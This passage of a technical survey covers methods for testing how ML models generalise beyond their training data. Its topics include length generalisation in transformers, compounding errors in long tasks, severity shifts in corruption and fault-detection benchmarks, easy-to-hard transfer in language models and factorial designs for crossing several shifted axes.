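1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. The solution is simple enough to write as a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Under the third condition, a shortcut is a shorter program that happens to agree with the intended one on the training data.

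Counting is a task that extends. Given the prompt "2 5", the model has to produce 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. A short program can choose each token:

1. Find the start and end numbers in the prompt.
2. If there is no output yet, write the start number.
3. If the last output equals the end number, stop.
4. Otherwise, write the last output plus one.

Zhou and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 numbers, and the models were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150, the longest tested. But when all the training sequences had the same length, the models didn't generalize to longer ones at all. A rule such as "stop after 20 numbers" would have fitted that training data as well as the correct rule, which doesn't depend on length.

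In the parity task, a model has to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The models did no better than chance on strings at least five tokens longer than those in training. The obvious method is to go through the string and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1, which takes a loop. The alternative is to add up the 1s and check whether the total is even, but longer strings have totals that never occurred in training.

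The failure was specific to answering without writing down intermediate steps. Zhou and colleagues labelled the positions in the string and trained models to write the running parity after each one, so each new token required only a single switch. Most models trained on strings of more than 35 digits were then perfectly accurate on strings of 50.

Their work on addition shows that a test can use longer inputs without testing a longer calculation. When two random numbers are added, a carry into a column affects the carry out of it only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time. Long chains of carries, as in 381 + 619, are therefore rare even when the numbers have many digits. With labelled digits, models that wrote the answer from left to right succeeded on longer random sums but failed when the carry chains were longer too. Training on an even mix of chain lengths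 fixed this.

### What the theory guarantees

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved part of the conjecture. They used a related language, C-RASP, whose basic operation counts how many positions so far meet some condition. To check whether a string has more a's than b's, a program counts both and compares the totals. The theorem covers an idealised learner that fits all inputs up to length n/2 perfectly and is biased towards simple transformers. If a C-RASP program can solve the task, then once n exceeds some length N₀, the learner is also right on all inputs up to length n.

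They also proved that some tasks fall outside this guarantee. Parity does because it has no C-RASP program. Copying an arbitrary string does because, in the transformers that the theorem covers, the first N symbols can pass on only an amount of information proportional to log N, while copying them may require all N symbols. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that a transformer can still copy strings of any one fixed length, so success at the training length isn't evidence that a model will succeed at longer lengths.

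Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The theory correctly predicted which tasks the transformers could still do on the longer inputs. The tasks included 17 simple formal languages whose pattern of successes and failures had puzzled researchers.

The theorem doesn't give a value for N₀. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general, even those with only two layers. For transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, a bound exists, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

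This helps explain an apparent counterexample. Parity restricted to strings with at most k ones has a C-RASP program, yet transformers fail to extend it to longer strings even at values such as k = 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, showed that the number of training examples that guarantees success grows exponentially with k for this task, but only polynomially for checking whether a string has more than k ones. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that transformers can't extend restricted parity, but the difference matches the experiments.

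The length of the training examples can matter more than their number. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derived an error bound for random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s. The bound is inversely proportional to

N × P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C)

Here N is the number of examples, C is a length that depends on the models, and the second factor is the probability of at least C successes in K tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. This probability is a lower bound on how often an example is long enough to be informative. With s = 2 and C = 10, it is 0.1% at K = 10 and 59% at K = 20, so doubling the length K has the same effect as multiplying N by about 600. Doubling K again, to 40, raises the probability to almost 100%, which has the same effect as multiplying N by less than 2.

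Existing theories don't fully predict how transformers handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with the behaviour of small transformers trained on inputs of 8 to 32 symbols and tested on up to 256. C-RASP did best, with 13 of 16 predictions correct. It wrongly predicted success on two tasks with nested brackets and failure on a simple lookup task. Across the theories, predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success, because training may not find a transformer that solves a task even when one exists.

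Researchers still have to test a particular model on shifted data to find out how it behaves there. A model that fails at length 150 after training on lengths up to 50 might have succeeded with training on lengths up to 100. A model that succeeds at 150 may still fail at 1,500.

### Compounding errors

A model can succeed less often on longer solutions even if it applies the same rule equally reliably at every step. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, the model completes ten steps correctly 90% of the time and a hundred steps 37% of the time.

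If each step has accuracy p, the success rate falls to 50% at a task length of ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore look like a large improvement in ability on long tasks.

A tester can't tell compounding errors from a change of rule by the final score alone. A model that makes no mistakes for 90 steps and then gets each remaining step right 90% of the time completes 100 steps without error 35% of the time, almost the same as a model with a steady 99% accuracy per step. The tester also has to measure accuracy per step as length grows, counting a step as right if it follows correctly from the model's own previous state. For example, if a running total should be 41 but the model has 40, and the next number is 7, then 47 counts as right. Constant accuracy per step suggests compounding errors. A sharp drop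 just beyond the training lengths suggests that the model's rule works only on short cases, or that the model wasn't trained on the later positions.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, applied this measure to language models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

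Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs got longer, so compounding wasn't the whole explanation. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs are difficult in themselves. This decline almost disappeared in the largest models. But the models, including the largest, did worse when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way.

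A gradual decline in accuracy per step isn't proof of a shortcut, because a model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. A tester can check for this by giving the model a correct history. If accuracy recovers, the model still has the right rule and its own mistakes were disrupting it. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

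### A faithful map and unreliable navigation

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best model, which learned from random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. But a map reconstructed from its routes was full of streets that don't exist, and they concluded that the model was far from having recovered the real street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activity to represent a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually chose the move that led from the new intersection to the goal. The edits are stronger evidence than reading the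 position alone because they show that the model uses the information.

Most of the failures came when the taxi had already made many moves and still had many to go. In the test that had produced the strange map, the typical route started 32 moves from its goal, compared with 9 in training. States where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal made up 5.4% of the states the model visited in the test but 57.4% of its off-map failures. Failures were about 24 times as frequent in these states as in the others. In data like the training set, only 0.1% of states were of this kind.

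In these states, the internal signal for the taxi's position was unusually weak, and signals for other intersections could interfere with it. The model then sometimes produced a turn that would have been legal at another intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The original test correctly found that the model was unreliable on such routes, but it was a mistake to infer that the model had no accurate map. The model was mostly losing track of its position on an accurate map.

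### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A similar disagreement arose over language models that reason in writing before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping checkers, a river crossing and rearranging stacked blocks.

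On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

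One objection was that the longest answers exceeded the models' token limits. Claude and DeepSeek were limited to about 64,000 tokens. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 32,767 moves, so even at three tokens per move the answer would need about 98,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a program that prints the solution, rather than a list of moves. The models were highly accurate at 15 disks and used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

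This shows that the models could express the general method, but not that they could carry it out. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also common in textbooks, so a model might recall one. The length limit can't explain everything either, because *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the original models as deteriorating sharply beyond about eight disks, where the solution has only 255 moves.

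*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also notes that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Failing to solve those isn't evidence about a model's reasoning, so this part of the collapse should be disregarded.

Sinha and colleagues offer a third explanation. The models began the Tower of Hanoi correctly, so they seemed to know the plan, and their mistakes came in carrying it out. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of finishing without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99.9% per move, success would fall like this:

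| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

On a chart with the number of disks on the horizontal axis, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model applies the same rule just as reliably throughout. Sinha's explanation also fits another of Apple's findings, that giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help. If the models already had the algorithm, supplying it would add little.

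But compounding errors don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. The number of moves also isn't a good measure of difficulty across puzzles. The *Comment* points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to choose, while rearranging blocks takes fewer moves but more searching. The final scores therefore don't establish Apple's broader conclusion, though they show that the models were unreliable on long solutions. Accuracy per move, measured separately for each puzzle size, would be better evidence of why they were unreliable.

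Later models can carry out much longer sequences. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An 11-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 2,047 moves, so GPT-5 reached lengths at which the earlier models had failed. Adding numbers is a different task from the puzzle, since the order doesn't matter and there are no pegs to track, but the result makes a general limit of a few hundred steps unlikely.

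Much of this ability depends on writing out intermediate steps. Without them, the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. Altabaa and colleagues found a similar limit in October 2026, when they tested five language models with reasoning switched off. On inputs of size 128, no model solved parity, and between them the models solved only two of the 17 tasks.

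## Holding out severities

To hold out severities, a designer trains a model on disturbances of one strength and tests it on weaker or stronger ones. The severity might be the amount of noise in a picture, the depth of a notch in a steel beam, the strength of a signal injected into a language model, or the difficulty of a maths problem. Engineers often need a model trained on severe damage to detect mild damage, because badly damaged parts are easy to make in a workshop but a detector is most useful while the damage is slight. Training on mild cases and testing on severe ones matters when extremes are rare, or when problems are too hard for people to label reliably.

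Severe cases are easier if the model has to detect the disturbance, because a stronger disturbance is easier to see, but they are harder if the disturbance gets in the way of the task, as fog does in a photograph.

### What a severity level means

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 image corruptions, each generated by program at five severity levels. The effects range from negligible to devastating. The levels are in order within each corruption, but level 3 fog and level 3 brightness need not be equally harmful. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

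To make corruptions more comparable, they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image network. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at level s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

ResNet-50, a later network, averaged 76.7% over all 15 corruptions, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. But ResNet-50 also had a much lower error rate on clean pictures, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When the researchers subtracted each network's clean error first, ResNet-50 scored 105%, which means corruption added slightly more errors to it than to AlexNet.

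Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the overall difficulty of each corruption, but it doesn't put the severity levels on a common scale. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise visibly reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used vision model, from level 3, and the closely related shot noise only from level 4. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object completely.

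Which of two disturbances is more severe can depend on the model. In *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify the type of a short circuit from simulated voltages and currents, then degraded the test measurements. The table gives macro-F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test measurements | Neural network | Boosted decision trees |
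|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.991 | 0.745 |
| Noise with a tenth of the signal's power | 0.982 | 0.274 |
| Currents clipped at 30% of their peak | 0.959 | 0.534 |

Clipping harmed the neural network more than noise did, and the reverse was true for the trees. No single ranking of these two disturbances fits both models, so a designer can't match severity levels across functional forms without choosing a reference model.

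Severity levels can also be set by their effect on a chosen observer. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) took this approach because ImageNet-C no longer distinguished well between leading models. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, and the web collections that modern models train on already contain many noisy, blurred and compressed pictures, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the corruptions. LAION-C instead uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures with similar colours. The researchers tuned the levels so that accuracy fell gradually from nearly perfect to chance, and at the top level either people or a standard vision model could only guess.

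The best models matched or beat the best of the 19 people tested on these distortions, a large change since 2019. But ordinary image edits can still cause errors. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta and found that they were generally not robust to edits such as compression and changes in contrast. The edits altered the models' embeddings and reduced accuracy on tasks that used those embeddings.

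### Lost signal and failed transfer

A model can do worse on cases of a new severity because they contain less information, or because the rule it learned doesn't suit them. A simple detector shows how to separate these two causes.

Suppose a healthy sensor gives normally distributed readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a disturbance of size s raises the mean to s. If healthy and disturbed readings are equally common, the best detector raises an alarm when the reading exceeds s/2. A detector trained on disturbances of size 4 therefore learns a threshold of 2. It classifies healthy readings and disturbances of size 4 correctly with the same probability, Φ(2), so its balanced accuracy is 97.7%.

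When disturbances have size 1, the same detector still classifies 97.7% of healthy readings correctly but catches only 15.9% of disturbed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 56.8%. The best possible detector for size 1 has a threshold of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of Φ(0.5), or 69.1%.

| Trained on size | Tested on size | Threshold | Balanced accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
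| 4 | 1 | 2 | 56.8% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 84.6% | 97.7% |

Write a(i, j) for the accuracy after training on size i and testing on size j. The drop then splits into two parts:

a(4, 4) − a(4, 1) = [a(4, 4) − a(1, 1)] + [a(1, 1) − a(4, 1)]

The first bracket is lost signal, about 29 points that no detector could recover. The second is failed transfer, about 12 points that a better threshold would recover. Most of the 41-point generalisation gap therefore does not measure the quality of the learned rule.

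In the opposite direction, the generalisation gap hides the transfer failure. The detector trained on size 1 improves from 69.1% to 84.6% when the disturbances grow to size 4, so its gap is negative. Yet it is 13 points below the best possible score, because its low threshold causes false alarms on 31% of healthy readings. This failure is about as large as before, but the stronger signal more than makes up for it.

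Real tasks seldom have a known best possible score. To estimate one, a tester can take the model trained at a different severity, train a second model of the same kind on the same number of cases at the test severity, and score both on the same test set. The tester should report both scores, with the second model's as the estimated ceiling. It is only an estimate, because training at the test severity can also go badly, for instance if the cases are so faint that the model learns nothing from them.

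A detector can also fail to transfer without having learned a shortcut. The detector in the example uses the right feature with the wrong threshold. Its AUROC on size 1, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is 76%, the same as the best detector's. A different detector might learn to look for the flat tops that large disturbances leave in the signal when they push the sensor past its limit. Small disturbances leave no flat tops, so its AUROC on them would fall towards 50%, and changing the threshold wouldn't help. Comparing a detector's AUROC with the ceiling model's can distinguish a badly placed threshold from a feature that is missing at the new severity.

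### Fault resistance in both directions

Oelhaf and colleagues also tested transfer between severities. Their data came from 9,022 simulated short circuits on a network of 90-kilovolt lines. A short circuit with a lower resistance generally lets more current flow, which makes the fault more severe. The researchers trained models on the lower 80% of resistances and tested them on the top 20%, then trained on the upper 80% and tested on the bottom 20%. The models had to identify the type of fault and locate it along the line.

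| Task and model | Ordinary cross-validation | Test on high resistance | Test on low resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, neural network (macro-F1) | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Type, boosted trees (macro-F1) | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.725 |
| Location, neural network (error, % of line) | 10.20 | 10.33 | 12.34 |
| Location, boosted trees (error, % of line) | 14.78 | 16.79 | 14.30 |

The researchers describe performance as broadly similar, which is evidence against a shortcut that works only inside the training range. If the classifiers had depended on a feature that disappears at high resistance, for example, their scores in the second column should have been much lower. The neural network's macro-F1 fell only slightly, but its shortfall from a perfect score nearly tripled, from 0.009 to 0.025.

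The shift was also moderate, because each test range borders its training range and the middle 60% of resistances is in both training sets. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model trained only on weak faults would work on strong ones.

Oelhaf and colleagues caution that the cross-validation figures don't come from training sets of matched size. A smaller training set could cause a drop unrelated to resistance, and a larger one could hide a drop. The figures also average over all resistances, so they aren't an upper limit for either test range. The trees located low-resistance faults slightly better than faults in general, but low-resistance faults may be easier to locate. If so, a model trained on them might have done better still.

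A matched comparison would be possible with these data. A fifth of the episodes is about 1,800, so a tester could set aside 400 for the test, train one model on the other 1,400, and train a second on 1,400 episodes from the rest of the severity range. The difference between the two models' scores on the 400 test episodes would measure transfer much more directly.

### Easy-to-hard generalisation in language models

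For language models, researchers have studied severity mainly as the difficulty of a question. They want to know whether training on easy questions is enough for a model to answer difficult questions, because people can't reliably label the hardest ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used a ceiling comparison. They gave models either easy or hard examples, in equal numbers, and tested them on hard questions. In some experiments the examples were in the prompt, and in others they were 160 cases for further training. The measure was the share of the supervision gap recovered:

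(Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

All three terms are scores on hard questions, one after training on easy examples, one after training on hard examples and one without training. The share recovered was usually between 70% and 100%, across four sets of questions and several ways of defining difficulty. The threshold detector that moved from size 4 to size 1 would recover only a little over a third, if guessing counts as its untrained score.

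Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, the recovered share was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade examples.

The models had already trained on huge amounts of text, which may have included college-level material. Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy examples draw out knowledge a model already has, and don't conclude that the examples teach entirely new skills. They also couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the original training data. The result is therefore more useful as advice about fine-tuning than as evidence that a model can learn an easy skill and extend it to hard cases.

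Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, distinguish between producing an answer and judging one. They trained an evaluator on competition maths problems of levels 1 to 3, then used it to score answers to problems of levels 4 and 5. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so the ability to check might extend further.

The best small model, which was trained with the evaluator's scores as a reward, solved 34.0% of 500 test problems, up from 28.8% before this stage. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or only about three more problems. The evidence from programming is stronger. An evaluator trained on introductory tasks picked the best of 16 programs for each of 300 harder, interview-level tasks. This raised the success rate from 3.3% to 10.7%,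 while a model that had trained on all levels and gave a single answer reached 5.0%.

Sun and colleagues chose not to report a recovered share, because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on every level. Hase and colleagues give one possible reason. When they assumed hard examples had twice as many wrong labels as easy ones, training on easy examples could produce better scores on hard questions. A recovered share can therefore exceed 100%, so a trained ceiling is only a reference point.

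### Later results

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They defined difficulty by how thousands of language models had answered each question, using a method from educational testing in which

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The researchers sorted the questions in six datasets into ten bins of increasing difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

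Improvements were largest in the bins closest to the training bin and shrank with distance. In distant bins, whether easier or harder, fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On one collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones.

The finer bins probably explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, whose results also weakened at the widest gap. But Kordi and colleagues measured improvement over the untrained model and left out the comparison with training on the same bin, so there is no ceiling to compare the gains with. A small gain on the hardest bin might mean that training on easy questions doesn't transfer, or that no training set of that size would have helped. Some bins were very small, with about 76 questions in the smallest dataset.

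Experiments with reinforcement learning have also had mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small problems improved results on larger ones for every method except ordinary fine-tuning. *POPE* (2026) found no meaningful transfer from easy to hard problems. Adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress, but the model eventually solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone.

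Training on hard data can fail because, in reinforcement learning, a model learns from its rewards only if it sometimes gets the answer right. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) selected problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts, and standard reinforcement learning on them brought little or no improvement. A ceiling model trained on such problems would score badly even if they were solvable, and the tester would mistake the failed training for lost signal.

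Training on a mixture or sequence of difficulties often works better than training on only easy or only hard tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training on hard tasks generally gave larger gains than training on easy ones, but training on easy tasks and then hard ones usually gave the best results. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which studies models that learn from a stronger model's feedback, found that training on either extreme of difficulty generally did worse than training on a mixture.

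### Human difficulty and model difficulty

These experiments rely on the hard questions being hard for the model. Kordi and colleagues object that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and answer length, have little consistent relation to which questions models get wrong. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty in one set of maths problems and −0.08 in another. If a "hard" test set contains many questions that are easy for the model, success on it is weak evidence of transfer.

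Other comparisons find a modest relation between what people and models find difficult. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles with 10,000 human solvers each and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the models' failure rates. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on deliberately obscured computer code. It found average correlations with human difficulty of about 0.24 to 0.30 for models trained to reason, and no significant relation for other models.

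Asking a language model to rate difficulty doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the difficulty students experienced.

The objection weakens Hase et al.'s result but doesn't refute it. In their experiments, accuracy was lower on questions that people find harder, so the human scales worked on average even if they ranked individual questions poorly. Hase et al. also found similar transfer when they measured difficulty by models' own errors.

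Model-based scales can also go out of date as models improve. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tried to estimate a problem's difficulty from the internal activity of 60 models. For one set of competition maths problems, their estimates correlated with human ratings at about 0.88. Difficulty scores derived from model performance were harder to estimate this way. As one small model improved through reinforcement learning, its activity predicted human ratings better and model-based scores less well. This is a reason to keep human ratings alongside model-based ones when comparing models from different years. It doesn't make human ratings the right scale for every test, because a model can represent how hard a problem is for people without performing worse on the problems people find hard.

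## Separating several axes at once

A detector in use may meet an unfamiliar kind of fault on an unfamiliar machine, and the fault may also be fainter and longer than any in the training data. Tests that change one axis at a time can't show how well the detector will perform in such a case, because the combined effect of several changes isn't always the sum of their separate effects. A test that changes every axis at once measures this performance but doesn't identify which change caused a failure. A design that tests every combination of values on the axes includes both kinds of test.

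### A design with 256 cells

Suppose each axis of a sensor-fault dataset has four values. The sites are four groups of machines, the forms are offset, noise, attenuation and slow drift, and there are four durations and four severities. Crossing them gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations, or cells. The designer holds out one value on each axis (say, the fourth group of machines, slow drift, the longest duration and the faintest severity) and trains only on cells with no held-out values.

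| New axes | Number of cells | What the cells measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3⁴ = 81 | Performance in familiar conditions, on cases set aside from training |
| One | 4 × 3³ = 108 | The effect of each new value by itself (27 cells per axis) |
| Two | 6 × 3² = 54 | Whether two changes together do more harm than their separate effects suggest (9 cells per pair) |
| Three | 4 × 3 = 12 | The same for three changes (3 cells per trio) |
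| Four | 1 | Performance when no value is familiar |

Training covers all 81 combinations of the familiar values, so this design doesn't test familiar values in new combinations. The designer can add such a test by withholding some of them from training. If the familiar values on each axis are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the designer can withhold, for every site a and form b, the combination with duration a + b and severity a + 2b, where each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 3. These nine combinations contain each pair of values from different axes exactly once. The 72 left for training contain every such pair eight times, so no axis predicts another.

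### What a pooled score hides

Two hypothetical detectors both score 95% in familiar conditions. The first falls to chance accuracy when the form is new, but changes in site, duration or severity don't affect it. The second loses 11.25 percentage points for each axis that differs from training, whichever it is.

| Test cells | Guesses on new forms | Loses 11.25 points per new axis |
|---|---|---|
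| New form only | 50% | 83.75% |
| New site, duration or severity only | 95% | 83.75% |
| All cells with one new axis | 83.75% | 83.75% |
| All cells with two new axes | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| All cells with three new axes | 61.25% | 61.25% |
| The all-new cell | 50% | 50% |
| All 175 shifted cells | 78.5% | 78.5% |

The two detectors have the same pooled score and the same score for each number of new axes. Only the separate scores for each axis show that one detector does poorly on new forms and the other has a more general problem. This matters for benchmarks such as *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which tests robot controllers that act on camera images and written instructions, and groups its combined disturbances by how many categories they involve. This grouping is useful for summarizing how performance declines, but the cause may be visible only within a group.

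In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate from video how much of a task a robot has completed. Its mean error on 3,515 held-out recordings was 7.56. They split the recordings by whether the task was familiar and whether the robot's performance was expert or included mistakes. For expert performances, the error was 6.4 on familiar tasks and 6.0 on new ones. For performances with mistakes, it was 9.6 on familiar tasks and 9.5 on new ones. New tasks made almost no difference, while mistakes raised the error by about 3 points. Since the training data also included failed and corrected attempts, this is probably because recordings with mistakes are harder, not because the model failed to generalise.

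Two-axis cells can reveal a shortcut that every one-axis test misses. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for either a sudden step or a large reading. It catches a large drift by its size and a faint offset by its step, so it passes the tests of new form and new severity. A faint drift has neither sign, and the detector misses it. The interaction between the axes measures this:

I = a(both new) − a(form new) − a(severity new) + a(neither new)

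Here a is accuracy. If the detector scores 95% in the other three groups and 50% when both are new, I is −45 points. A positive value is harder to interpret. If either change alone reduces accuracy from 95% to 50%, the detector is already at chance, and both together can't reduce it much further. If accuracy stays at 50% with both changes, I is +45 points for that reason alone.

The choice of scale matters too. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another benchmark for robot controllers, measures the covariance between two disturbances among successful trials. If the designer applies the disturbances independently, this has the same sign as

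s(both) × s(neither) − s(first only) × s(second only)

where s is the success rate. The covariance is zero when the disturbances multiply the success rate by independent factors, while I is zero when their effects add. Suppose success is 90% without disturbances, 60% with either one and 35% with both. Adding the losses would predict 30%, but multiplying the factors would predict 40%. The same result is better than expected by one measure and worse by the other, so a claim that two changes "compound" needs a stated baseline.

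### Filling the all-new cell

If a designer spreads 2,560 test cases evenly over the 256 cells, the all-new cell gets ten. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or 12.6 percentage points. A 95% interval of about ±5 points requires roughly 250 cases in the cell. An even spread would then require about 63,000 cases in total, so it makes more sense to collect extra cases for this cell.

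The cases also have to be independent, so 250 faults on a single machine would not be enough. It is better for each value of the site axis to be a group of machines, with the cases in the all-new cell spread across the group. The same problem arises with forms, because adding more drift cases makes the score for drift more precise but still tests only one new form.

Rotating the held-out values helps, and four training runs are enough to hold out every value once. Making each cell the all-new cell in turn would take 256 runs. However, rotation changes what the test measures on an ordered axis. Holding out the faintest severity tests extrapolation beyond the training range, while holding out a middle severity tests interpolation within it.

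The cell in which every axis is new also needs a ceiling comparison, as tests of severity do. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026), for example, tests robot controllers under 19 disturbances and then under all of them at once. The combination may remove information that the task requires.

### Correlated axes

A test set can't separate the axes if some of its cells are empty. Suppose a detector scores 70% on mild faults of familiar forms, 80% on medium ones and 95% on severe ones, and a new form lowers its accuracy by 15 points at every severity. If the new form occurs only in severe cases, the detector scores 80% on it. Its average on familiar forms across the three severities is 81.7%, so the new form seems to lower accuracy by less than 2 points. Comparing only severe cases gives the correct drop of 15 points, but the data don't show how the detector would do on mild cases of the new form.

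A correlation in the training data causes a different problem. If every drift in the training data is severe, a detector can learn to report drift only when the reading is large. Mild drift is then a new combination, but counting new values on each axis would miss it, because the training data already include drift and mild faults of other forms.

Designers can create such correlations themselves when they split the data. Withholding every cell that combines one particular form with one particular severity removes nine of the 81 training cells, as many as the balanced scheme above. But that form then appears in training only with the other two severities. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as selection bias, where the split correlates properties that are independent in the full dataset.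 Testing on an entirely new pair is stricter than the balanced test, but the split also gives the model a shortcut to learn.

Sometimes a test set can't cover every combination of axes because some combinations are impossible. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) built visual puzzles from rules about shapes and lines. A puzzle can't have one rule for the number of shapes and an unrelated rule for which positions they fill, because the positions determine the number, so they never used both kinds of rule in the same puzzle. When axes constrain one another, a designer should leave out the impossible combinations and report which comparisons remain.

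### Abstract reasoning puzzles

The puzzles are modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses among eight candidates, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. Barrett and colleagues generated each puzzle from one to four of 29 possible rules. A rule combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" means the shapes get steadily lighter or darker along the rows or columns.

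This structure let them hold out attribute values, whole rules or combinations of rules. They designed a network that compares pictures in pairs. For each of eight versions of the dataset, they trained it on 1.2 million puzzles and tested it on 200,000. The second column of the table describes what was new in the shifted test.

| Version | What is new | Same-distribution test | Shifted test | Gap, points |
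|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the individual puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% | 0.4 |
| Interpolation | Sizes and colours mostly between the training values | 79.0% | 64.4% | 14.6 |
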